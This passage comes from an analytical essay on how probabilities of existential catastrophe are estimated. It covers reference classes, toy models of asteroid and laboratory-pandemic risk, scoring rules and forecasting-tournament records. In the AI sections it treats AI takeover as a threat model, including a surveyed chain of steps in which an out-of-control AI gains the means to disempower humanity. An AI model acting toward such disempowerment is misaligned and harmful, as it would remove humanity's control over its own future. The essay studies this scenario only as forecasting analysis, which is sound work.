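Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects this line of thought. He agrees that, for any given true rate, survivors will find too few eruptions in their record. But survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and he shows that the two effects cancel out. Suppose a planet with life has had 2 eruptions in 22 periods, and we want to know whether the chance per period is 1 in 11 or 1 in 2. Life is about 79,000 times more likely to survive all 22 periods if the chance is 1 in 11. Given that life survived, a record of exactly 2 eruptions is about 15 times more likely if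 the chance is 1 in 2. Dividing the first number by the second shows that the evidence as a whole favours 1 in 11 by about 5,000 to 1. Getting 2 heads in 22 tosses would favour a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a fair coin by the same ratio, so someone who ignores the shadow and uses the observed frequency gets the right answer.

Thomas thinks a misleading comparison makes the shadow seem important. A woman who catches only large fish in a net with six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish, because the size of the holes has nothing to do with which fish are in the pond. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish there, the large holes would be good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, the fact that people have survived so long is evidence about how dangerous their planet is. Thomas also imagines a Martian who reads the Earth's geological record. She would exist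 whether or not life on Earth had ended, so the shadow does not affect her, yet she has essentially the same evidence about eruptions as we do. It would be odd if we had to draw different conclusions from it than she does.

The arithmetic in Thomas's argument is easy to check, but its philosophical part is more open.

Leslie's doomsday argument rests on the idea that a person who learns she is one particular observer among many may have reason to favour worlds with few observers. Thomas sets this idea aside because he thinks ordinary reasoning about coins should not depend on how many people a coin toss might create, though he expects others to disagree. Anyone who reasons this way also faces the reference class problem, because she must say whether she is a typical human, a typical intelligent being or a typical member of some other group. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations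 of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the choice makes no real difference as long as the group is large enough, though they leave the formal theory for later work.

This dispute makes little practical difference for human extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accepted that the shadow might exist and tested how much it could distort their bounds. In their simplest model, where the ability to study the past arises by chance, the bounds never changed by more than a factor of two. If extinction were very likely, the few species that survived to study their past would mostly have developed that ability early, so their records would be short. The bounds fail only if the ability cannot arise in much less than 200,000 years. They found this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.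 Thomas thinks even their small correction is a mistake and the original bounds stand.

### Classes for dangers that people create

Sceptics often have another reference class in mind, predictions of doom, all of which have failed so far. If we treat each prediction as a trial, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of 1/(k + 2) after k failures, so a list of 200 failures would give about 0.5%. But the result depends on which predictions are on the list. The man who bet on the end of the world at the 1999 eclipse and the people who worried that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere had very different reasons. A sceptic can make any warning look absurd by adding enough failed predictions to the list. Besides, someone who gives a one in six chance of catastrophe this century has not predicted doom, since they think there is a five in six chance that none will happen.

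Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* compiles a more careful set of reference classes for artificial general intelligence that surpasses humans. One class consists of threats that people have plausibly said could cause extinction and whose rate someone has estimated, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons. The average risk in this class is only about 0.005% over fifty years. But the class leaves out dangers nobody can estimate, and the easiest dangers to estimate are natural ones, which humanity's survival so far already shows to be small. Freitas-Groff adds that AI may be more dangerous than an accident because it can pursue goals.

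Past inventions seem a more natural comparison. None of those that once looked threatening has caused extinction, so Freitas-Groff used the starting assumption that favours values near 0 and 1, which gives a chance of 0.5/(k + 1) after k harmless inventions. His results for fifty years range from 0.6%, which the formula gives for 81 past inventions, to 6.3%, which it gives for about seven. He counted both individual inventions and broad categories of them, and nobody can say which way of counting is right. He also estimated that about 14% of inventions that people might have expected to transform society do so. That is relevant to how powerful AI might become, but transforming society is different from causing extinction.

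The class that gives the highest numbers is the displacement of one species by another. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after humans arrived. If advanced AI is to humans as humans were to mammoths, the base rate is 50%. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no other that has driven a species to extinction. The same extinctions therefore give a rate of about 6% if the class is "arrivals of a great ape", and 0.1% if it is "arrivals of a primate", of which there are some 450 species.

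It is also unclear whether any of these numbers applies to AI. Humans killed off other animals by hunting them, spreading disease and taking over their habitat. Freitas-Groff replies that these are all ways of using resources without regard for one's neighbours, which is what people fear from AI. But people will at least have the chance to influence the goals of AI systems, whereas other animals had no part in designing humans. As a further difficulty, he cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's point that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much more intelligent.

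### Grexit and degrees of uniqueness

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, and conclude that none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They write that uniqueness is "a matter of degree, not kind", and don't claim that other events have a correct reference class. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data she uses, which is good enough for her business. Political events are harder to estimate, and extinction by AI is at the far end of the scale.

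Tetlock is more hopeful about events that look unique, such as "Grexit", the possibility that Greece would leave the euro. No country had left by 2015, but he points out that a forecaster could treat Grexit as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. He argues that past cases are useful even for shocks such as the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such events may be the most unusual in geopolitics, but think they are far less unusual than extinction by AI.

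Tetlock's example shows that an event without precedent can have a reference class, but it gives less support to headline estimates of extinction risk. Negotiations sometimes fail and sometimes succeed, and states sometimes withdraw from agreements, so each of Tetlock's classes for Grexit contains both outcomes and has a base rate above zero. No class of events in human history contains a human extinction. A forecaster therefore has to use either a class with no extinctions, where the estimate depends on the starting date and the starting assumption, or a class of other species, where it depends on how much humans resemble them.

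Hazards also differ in how many of the steps to catastrophe have precedents. Wars, nuclear crises and pandemics have happened many times, so a forecaster can find a base rate for the early stages of a nuclear or biological catastrophe and lacks one only for the step from disaster to extinction. Near misses can add to these records. Beard, Rowe and Fox cite Gordon Woo, who recommends studying them because historical data are likely to underrepresent very rare events. Even the early stages of an AI catastrophe have no close precedent, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is an extreme case. Their argument is therefore weaker against an estimate for nuclear war than against one for AI.

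### Averaging the classes

If no class is clearly right, a forecaster can average several. Freitas-Groff did this with the classes he collected, giving the most weight to the displacement of species and the second most to known extinction threats. For extinction within fifty years of superhuman AI, the ordinary weighted average was 3.75%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes a root, was 0.03%, more than a hundred times lower.

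The choice of averaging method makes a large difference to the combined estimate from Laplace's rule. The ordinary average of its two answers, 47% and 0.04%, is about 24%, because the larger number dominates however small the other is. Their geometric mean is about 1.3%. An ordinary average makes sense if exactly one class has the right rate and the weights are our credences about which one. A geometric mean makes more sense if every class gives a rough estimate of the same underlying number. Nobody knows which of these assumptions holds for reference classes such as mammoths, asteroids and past inventions.

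Choosing the weights and deciding what to include are matters of judgement too. Freitas-Groff's classes include defective products, from recalled cars to withdrawn drugs, and the rates within that class alone range from 58.5% to about 2 in 10 billion. He calls the exercise rough and encourages readers to adjust his results by intuition. One of the averages for current AI systems is higher than the largest figure that went into it, which is impossible for a correctly calculated average. A blended figure like this is still partly an unmodeled estimate, because the weights depend on the forecaster's overall judgement.

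Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other with its own favourite class. Freitas-Groff fairly replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which ones a person needs to reach a given number. His own range for the probability of extinction by AI by 2070 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. A person near the top of that range has to give a lot of weight to what humans did to other animals, while someone near the bottom has to think that AI resembles asteroids and exploding stars more than it resembles a new species. Neither comparison is absurd, and we can't determine which is better by counting past cases.

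## Would an explicit model give a better number?

Critics are mostly right that the headline estimates don't come from models. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 66 sources on the likelihood of existential hazards. In 45% of them, the number came at least partly from somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument, and this was true of every source on AI. But critics also assume that a model would have given a better number, which is true for some hazards and doubtful for others.

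Beard, Rowe and Fox graded the available methods on four criteria. A method is rigorous if it makes good use of the little evidence there is. It handles uncertainty well if it shows how uncertain its answer is and helps correct the assessor's biases. It is accessible if a small research group can apply it, and it has utility if the results are credible and help people choose policies.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
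|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

A toy model is a short calculation from a few simple assumptions. Fault trees and Bayesian networks are diagrams of how smaller failures could combine into a large one. Toy models get a slightly lower grade for rigour than individual judgement does, though the grades are informal. A calculation can be so simple that it leaves out evidence a thoughtful person would consider.

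### From small asteroids to large ones

Modelling works best for asteroids, because astronomers can estimate how often large impacts happen from the record of small ones. Suppose an object 20 metres across, about the size of the one that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, arrives once every 60 years on average, and each tenfold increase in width makes impacts 200 times rarer.

| Width of asteroid | Average time between impacts |
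|---|---|
| 20 metres | 60 years |
| 200 metres | 12,000 years |
| 2 kilometres | 2.4 million years |
| 20 kilometres | 480 million years |

These round numbers are illustrative, but they are close to published estimates. On the same curve, a one-kilometre asteroid arrives about once in half a million years, the figure Bostrom cites. A 20-kilometre asteroid has about a two-in-a-billion chance of arriving in any given year. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an estimate of about one in a billion for a large impact.

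Astronomers can also check the pattern against the ages and sizes of craters and the number of asteroids they see through telescopes. For any particular asteroid, they can measure its position and speed and calculate whether it will hit Earth.

The step from impact to extinction has no such checks, since nobody knows how many people would survive the darkness and failed harvests. Beard, Rowe and Fox note that one asteroid expert, Clark Chapman, presented a great deal of evidence about the threat but used no specific method to get from it to his subjective conclusion. But large impacts are so rare that a bad judgement here can't inflate the estimate much. Even someone who thinks that every asteroid over a kilometre wide would kill everyone cannot put the risk above about 1 in 5,000 per century, which is the chance of such an impact.

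Researchers have extended other records in the same way, including deaths from biological attacks, deaths from influenza and the strength of solar flares. The estimated probability depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose one outbreak in ten kills at least a million people. If outbreaks become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, one in a hundred kills at least ten million. If they become ten times rarer with each extra million deaths, only one in ten billion does. Both curves fit the one-in-ten figure, and a short record may not show which is right. After comparing his own estimate for extreme magnetic storms with another researcher's, the geophysicist Jeffrey Love concluded only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

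### One model, two answers

In 2014 the United States paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and certain other viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause with a toy model. They multiplied the chance of an infection in a laboratory worker by the chance that the infection spreads around the world. American laboratories at the relevant safety level had reported four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of global spread between 5% and 60%, giving a risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year.

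The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam did such experiments, objected at a symposium that December: "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense" (quoted in Rozell 2015, *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*). The next month he published his own numbers, using the same two factors, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier 2015).

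None of the four infections involved a virus, so Fouchier began with a chance of infection below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year. He divided this by 10 because his staff were well trained and handled the virus inside airtight cabinets, by about 3 because they were vaccinated, and by 5 because they would take antiviral drugs after an accident. He began with the same 5% to 60% for the chance of spread, then divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated person would give off less virus, by another 100 because quarantine would keep that person away from almost everyone, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets. He concluded that an infection would escape his laboratory far less often than once in 33 billion years.

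| | From the American record | For the Rotterdam laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory per year | 0.2% | 1 in a million |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance of both per laboratory per year | About 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion |

The results differ by a factor of about 40 million. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses of this kind in 2017. These laboratories would start a pandemic about once every 70 to 700 years at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, but would let a virus escape only about once every two billion years at Fouchier's.

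Three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, account for a factor of 100,000 in this gap. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew how much safer his precautions were, and assumed "at least a factor of 10". Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called that factor arbitrary. They thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected person 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They also argued that he had counted some precautions twice, because many workers in the American record already had vaccines and prompt treatment.

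Their most damaging objection is that several of the safeguards work only if somebody notices the accident. Rozell cites an estimate that 5% to 15% of escapes would go undetected. Even at 5%, perfect quarantine would reduce the risk by at most a factor of 20, because it does nothing about undetected escapes. In three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff wrongly thought dangerous material was safe and moved it out of a secure laboratory, so the laboratory's precautions could not protect the people who received it.

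Rozell doubted that an independent assessment would produce agreement, partly because the two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence. A much more detailed assessment by the firm Gryphon Scientific reached a narrower range. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, report Gryphon's estimate that accidents in all American research of this type have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. Even the lower figure is hundreds of thousands of times Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory, and the number of laboratories is far too small to explain that gap.

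Unlike a bare opinion such as Leslie's 5%, the toy model lets readers of the two calculations see which factors cause the disagreement and look for evidence about them. But writing the calculations down did not make either number accurate.

### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

When an event has no precedent, a forecaster can break it into steps and estimate the probability of each one given that the earlier steps have happened. The cryptographer Martin Hellman did this for a nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, multiplying the probabilities of four successive events. Beard, Rowe and Fox note that he openly selected his evidence to avoid appearing "alarmist".

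Here is a chain of that type with invented numbers. Suppose a serious dispute between nuclear powers begins in 5% of years, 20% of such disputes become military crises, someone uses a nuclear weapon in 10% of those crises, and half of those cases become full nuclear wars. The annual risk is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000, which comes to about 5% over a century.

This calculation goes wrong if the steps are connected in a way the forecaster has missed. Suppose that leaders are equally likely to be calm or reckless. In a crisis, calm leaders use a weapon 1% of the time and, if they use one, escalate 10% of the time. For reckless leaders, the figures are 19% and 90%. The averages are still 10% and 50%, so a forecaster who multiplies them gets 5% for the last two steps together. The right answer is 8.6%, because most leaders who use a weapon are reckless. A connection can also make the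 product too high. If the first explosion would frighten both sides into stopping, a forecaster who bases the last step on how leaders behave in ordinary wars will overestimate the risk.

By contrast, leaving out a pathway always makes the answer too low. Carlsmith's model of AI risk multiplies the probabilities of six steps, and he got about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to about 10%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay on how to treat uncertainty in such models, surveyed 42 people interested in the subject about a similar chain of steps, which assumes that someone has already invented artificial general intelligence.

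| Step, if all earlier steps happen | Average answer | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% | 97% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 72.8% | 71% |
| Nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic | 62.5% | 44% |
| The AI gains the means to cause great damage | 85.1% | 38% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 21% |
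| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 19% |

The third step excludes the 37.5% chance that somebody does order a catastrophe. That branch holds about 27% of the total probability, more than the 19% that reaches the end. Excluding it makes sense here because the essay concerns only AI that is out of control. But treating 19% as the whole risk from AI would mean assuming that every deliberate misuse is harmless.

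The same people gave an average of 23.2% when asked directly for the chance of such a catastrophe. The two results are close, but this shows only that the respondents were fairly consistent, since both came from their own opinions.

The essay's headline figure from this survey is much lower, about 1.6%, because it accounts for how widely the answers varied. A low value at any one step makes the whole product low. If two steps are each equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 99%, the four combinations give products of 0.01%, about 1%, about 1% and 98%. Their average is 25%, but three of the four are 1% or less. One forecaster could report a risk of 25% and another that the risk is probably 1% or less, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

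Engineers have tools for finding missing pathways and representing hidden connections. They build a fault tree by starting from the disaster and working backwards, marking where any one cause would be enough and where several must coincide. A Bayesian network can also represent a single cause, such as an unnoticed infection, that makes several safeguards fail together. But somebody has to supply a probability for every connection, and when evidence is sparse, the result depends heavily on the modeller's starting assumptions. When Beard, Rowe and Fox wrote, nobody had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk.

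### The chance that the model is wrong

Even a careful model gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues showed how much this matters for very small numbers. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. If X happens, either A is true or it is not, so P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A). The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore:

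P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The first term is just under one in a billion. The second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

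A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Arguments can fail because of a slip in the calculation, a model that leaves something out, or a mistaken theory. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from within.

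Physicists have offered some of the smallest numbers. One analysis put the risk that a particle collider in New York State would turn the Earth into "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would make the chance of a flaw somewhere about 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom argued that the analysis had ignored the anthropic shadow. If Thomas is right about the shadow, the analysis needed little correction for it, and Tegmark and Bostrom were mistaken. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at a conference on catastrophic risks. No human argument is reliable enough on its own to support a number that small.

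The formula also applies to Fouchier's estimate. If there is a one in a thousand chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure is right, the risk is at least one in ten million per year, over 3,000 times Fouchier's figure.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without any plausible mechanism, refusing to drop it seems just as likely to do so. Independent arguments also make a conclusion more reliable. If three of them each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. This is a good reason to trust the asteroid estimates, which astronomers can support with evidence from craters, telescopes and observed impacts.

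The formula does not support high estimates. If a model gave a one in six chance of catastrophe, the same allowance for error would change it only from 16.67% to 16.65%. But the formula shows that a forecaster who relies on a model still has to use judgement, because no model can supply P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe when the model fails. In the example, raising that probability from one in a thousand to one in ten makes the final answer 1 in 10,000, and lowering it to one in a million makes the answer 1 in 500 million.

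People can at least set out their judgement more carefully. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, found that none of the existing estimates of extinction risk was based on a rigorous method. They compared seven methods and recommended combining them. In one, the assessor states how far each piece of evidence should change a person's belief, so that readers with different starting points can use her reasoning. In another, she imagines as many ways as she can for humanity to die out, then judges what share of all possible futures they represent. Beard, Rowe and Fox thought nobody had yet done either well for existential risk, though both require little more than writing down one's assumptions.

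### Does a missing model count against a danger?

Some critics go further and argue that a catastrophe deserves very low credence if nobody can describe in detail how it would happen. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, comes close to this view. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on his blog Reflective Altruism, he criticises writers who give an implausible claim a probability such as 1% without substantial new evidence, then point out that even 1% matters when the stakes are high. He thinks they should first argue for the 1%.

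Thorstad explained his reasons in *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast *Bio(un)ethical*. He regards any forecast as a mixture of truth, random noise and the biases of the forecaster's community. He thinks forecasts on questions as hard as the long-term future contain so much noise that we should almost completely ignore them. He would put the risk of extinction this century a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's one in six. Many species last for millions of years, and he can name only one mammal that a pandemic has driven to extinction, a rat from a single island.

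The argument from noise does not by itself support a low number. Suppose experts sound the alarm 60% of the time when a danger is real and 50% of the time when it is not. An alarm then moves someone who starts at 1 in 600 to 1 in 500, and someone who starts at 1 in 6 (about 17%) to 19%. Both people stay close to where they began, so Thorstad's low figure has to come from his starting point, which is also an unmodeled estimate and depends on his choice of reference class.

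Thorstad has a better argument, which he calls "regression to the inscrutable". Researchers have looked closely at asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, and he thinks they have found that none is likely to kill everyone. People who still give high estimates now attribute most of the risk to AI and engineered pandemics, where evidence is scarcest. He thinks the earlier results should have lowered their estimates for these hazards too.

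Whether he is right depends on why the earlier estimates were too high. Someone might give each of ten hazards a 1% chance of causing extinction, then learn that nine are harmless. If the hazards are unrelated, she should keep the tenth at 1%, and her total falls from about 10% to 1%. If the nine mistakes show that she tends to exaggerate danger, she should lower the tenth as well. She should raise it only if she has separate evidence that the total is high, and Thorstad says there is none. In practice, some lessons carry over better than others. Living in a remote place might help people survive either a pandemic or a nuclear war, but it would help less against an AI that was looking for them.

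The lack of a detailed account is evidence against a danger only if we would expect to have such an account of a real danger. We would expect one for a hazard that experts have studied openly for decades, but it is harder to say for engineered pandemics. Thorstad says that people who worry about these pandemics refused to tell him how one could kill everyone, because the information would be dangerous. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it means that outsiders can't judge whether the argument is good, or whether there is one.

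Pierson and Gibert objected that someone in 1750 who predicted Moon landings and the eradication of smallpox would have been right, but would have had hardly any evidence. Thorstad agreed that some implausible claims are true, but doubted that anyone could have picked them out from the thousands of equally implausible claims that were false. He also accepted that his disagreement with people who give high estimates is entirely about how plausible the claim was to begin with. After an hour of discussion, he said, the two sides usually agree that there is little evidence, but that disagreement remains.

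## Can anyone earn a track record on such forecasts?

A forecaster can't build a track record on human extinction. Her record has to come from other questions, and critics doubt that we could learn much from it about her estimate of existential catastrophe.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if it rains and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

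The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. The same forecast scores −ln 0.9, or 0.11, if it rains and −ln 0.1, or 2.30, if it doesn't.

The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most in how they treat extreme confidence. Suppose an event happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are close, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. Someone who called the event impossible gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no later success can offset. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the logarithmic score for this subject because it is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities.

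Both rules are "proper", which means that a forecaster expects her best score when she reports what she believes. If her credence is p and she reports f, her expected Brier score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals p(1 − p) + (f − p)². Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only if she reports p.

Some scholars want a rule that punishes underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because an underestimate could be fatal. Karger and colleagues think this would confuse forecasters and damage their credibility. They would rather give policymakers honest forecasts and let them decide which error is worse.

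A scoring rule reveals very little about a single forecast. If this century passes without an existential catastrophe, Ord's one in six will get a logarithmic score of 0.18, where lower is better, and a sceptic's one in a million will get almost exactly zero. That gap means the sceptic gave the actual outcome 1.2 times the probability that Ord did, which is weak evidence that the sceptic was the better judge. If humanity goes extinct instead, nobody will be left to compare the scores, so the lowest estimate of extinction will come out best in any comparison that people actually make.

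### Can a record expose exaggerated small risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an ideal record on other questions could not show that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

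They then estimate that each forecaster must answer about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, before there is a 95% chance that F has the better score. No one will ever answer that many, so they conclude that systematic exaggeration of rare risks is undetectable.

These figures depend on the assumption that F and G answer different questions, in which case most of the gap between their scores may come from differences between the questions. In a tournament, people usually answer the same questions. F and G would give identical answers to 99% of them, so luck on those questions would affect both scores equally and leave the gap unchanged.

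We can work out how much difference this makes. Let D be F's average advantage per question and V the variance of the difference between their scores on a question. After N questions, F's expected lead is N × D, and the standard deviation of the lead is √(N × V). F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so:

N = 1.645² × V / D², or about 2.71 × V / D²

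Let e be G's floor of 0.01. The two forecasters differ only when the true probability p is below e. If the event happens, G's logarithmic score is better by ln(e/p), because G gave the event a higher probability. If it doesn't happen, F's score is better by about e − p. F's average advantage for a given p is therefore about (e − p) − p × ln(e/p). Averaged over all values of p from 0 to e, this is e/2 − e/4, or e/4. A fraction e of all questions have a true probability below e, so D is e²/4, or 0.000025.

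If F and G answer the same questions, nearly all the variance, V, comes from the few unlikely events that happen. V is roughly the average of p × ln²(e/p). This is also e/4 on the questions where F and G differ and e²/4 overall, so N is about 2.71 × 4/e², or 108,000. If F and G answer different questions, every question adds its own random variation, so V is about 1/2 and N rises to about two billion.

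| Questions needed for a 95% chance that F is ahead | Different questions | Same questions | Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | About 2 billion | About 110,000 | About 1,100 |
| Brier score | About 2 trillion | About 80,000 | About 800 |

Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are lower than those in the first column because they worked out only the order of magnitude. The last column assumes that the organisers ask only about rare events, so that every question helps to tell the forecasters apart. These smallest figures are rough, because only about five of the 1,100 events would happen and the formula is most accurate when many do. An exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 1,400.

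Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose real probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if her estimates were right, the chance of none happening would be only 0.99^300, or 5%. It would take about 3,000 events to cast the same doubt on estimates of 0.1%, and 30,000 for 0.01%.

By the same reasoning, 17 events would be enough to test estimates of one in six. Ord's total is therefore large enough to test, but nobody has 17 independent events that resemble an existential catastrophe.

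Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is therefore too strong, but part of their argument is correct. Real forecasters don't know the true probabilities, and their ordinary mistakes would hide a small difference on rare events unless somebody scored those events separately. The events also need to be independent, but a single war could cause dozens of them at once.

Their stronger objection is that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction. A record on a thousand unlikely events would be more relevant, but the same doubt applies. Someone could be very good at judging the chances of coups, bank failures and earthquakes, all of which have happened before, and still have no idea whether an AI system could kill everyone.

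Under a proper scoring rule such as the logarithmic score, a forecaster who is unsure of a probability gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of the values she considers possible, weighted by her confidence in each. Suppose she is 90% confident that the chance of some disaster is 0.1% and 10% confident that it is 10%. The mean is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.09%. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrongly argue that the logarithmic score penalizes a missed catastrophe so heavily that she should report the high end of her range.

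| What she reports | Logarithmic score she should expect |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, the low end | 0.076 |
| 1.09%, the mean | 0.060 |
| 10%, the high end | 0.129 |

The high end gives her the worst score of the three. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that she should report the mean, but suggest that her "true belief" may be closer to the median, which here is 0.1%. The mean is much higher, at 1.09%, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is the probability she should give the disaster after allowing for both possibilities.

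### Records from the 2022 tournament

Superforecasters are people who have proven accurate on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included questions about long-term dangers to humanity and many whose answers could be checked within a few years. The organisers published the first scores in a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute paper, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* By then, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

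The superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts, whom the institute judged on questions in their own fields. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

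But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and another that extends the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, which is a poor reason to use them for existential risk. A rule that always predicts no change gives every unprecedented catastrophe a probability of zero, so its record on such events will be excellent until one occurs.

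Both groups were badly wrong about AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
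| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were closer than the superforecasters on AI but further off on climate technology, apparently because they expected faster technological change in both fields. The experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

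Superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd says he underestimated it too.

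The tournament's most important result for headline estimates is that accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so neither people who fear extinction nor people who dismiss it can cite better scores as support. Short-range forecasting skill may have no bearing on long-term questions, or 38 questions may be too few to reveal a modest connection, especially among participants whose scores were so close together.

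The surprises about AI make it more plausible that powerful AI will arrive soon, but they don't clearly support the people who fear it. A forecaster can expect rapid progress without expecting disaster, and none of the 38 questions tested whether AI would lead to disaster. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters thought 1% likely and experts 9%.

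### Forecasts over 25 years

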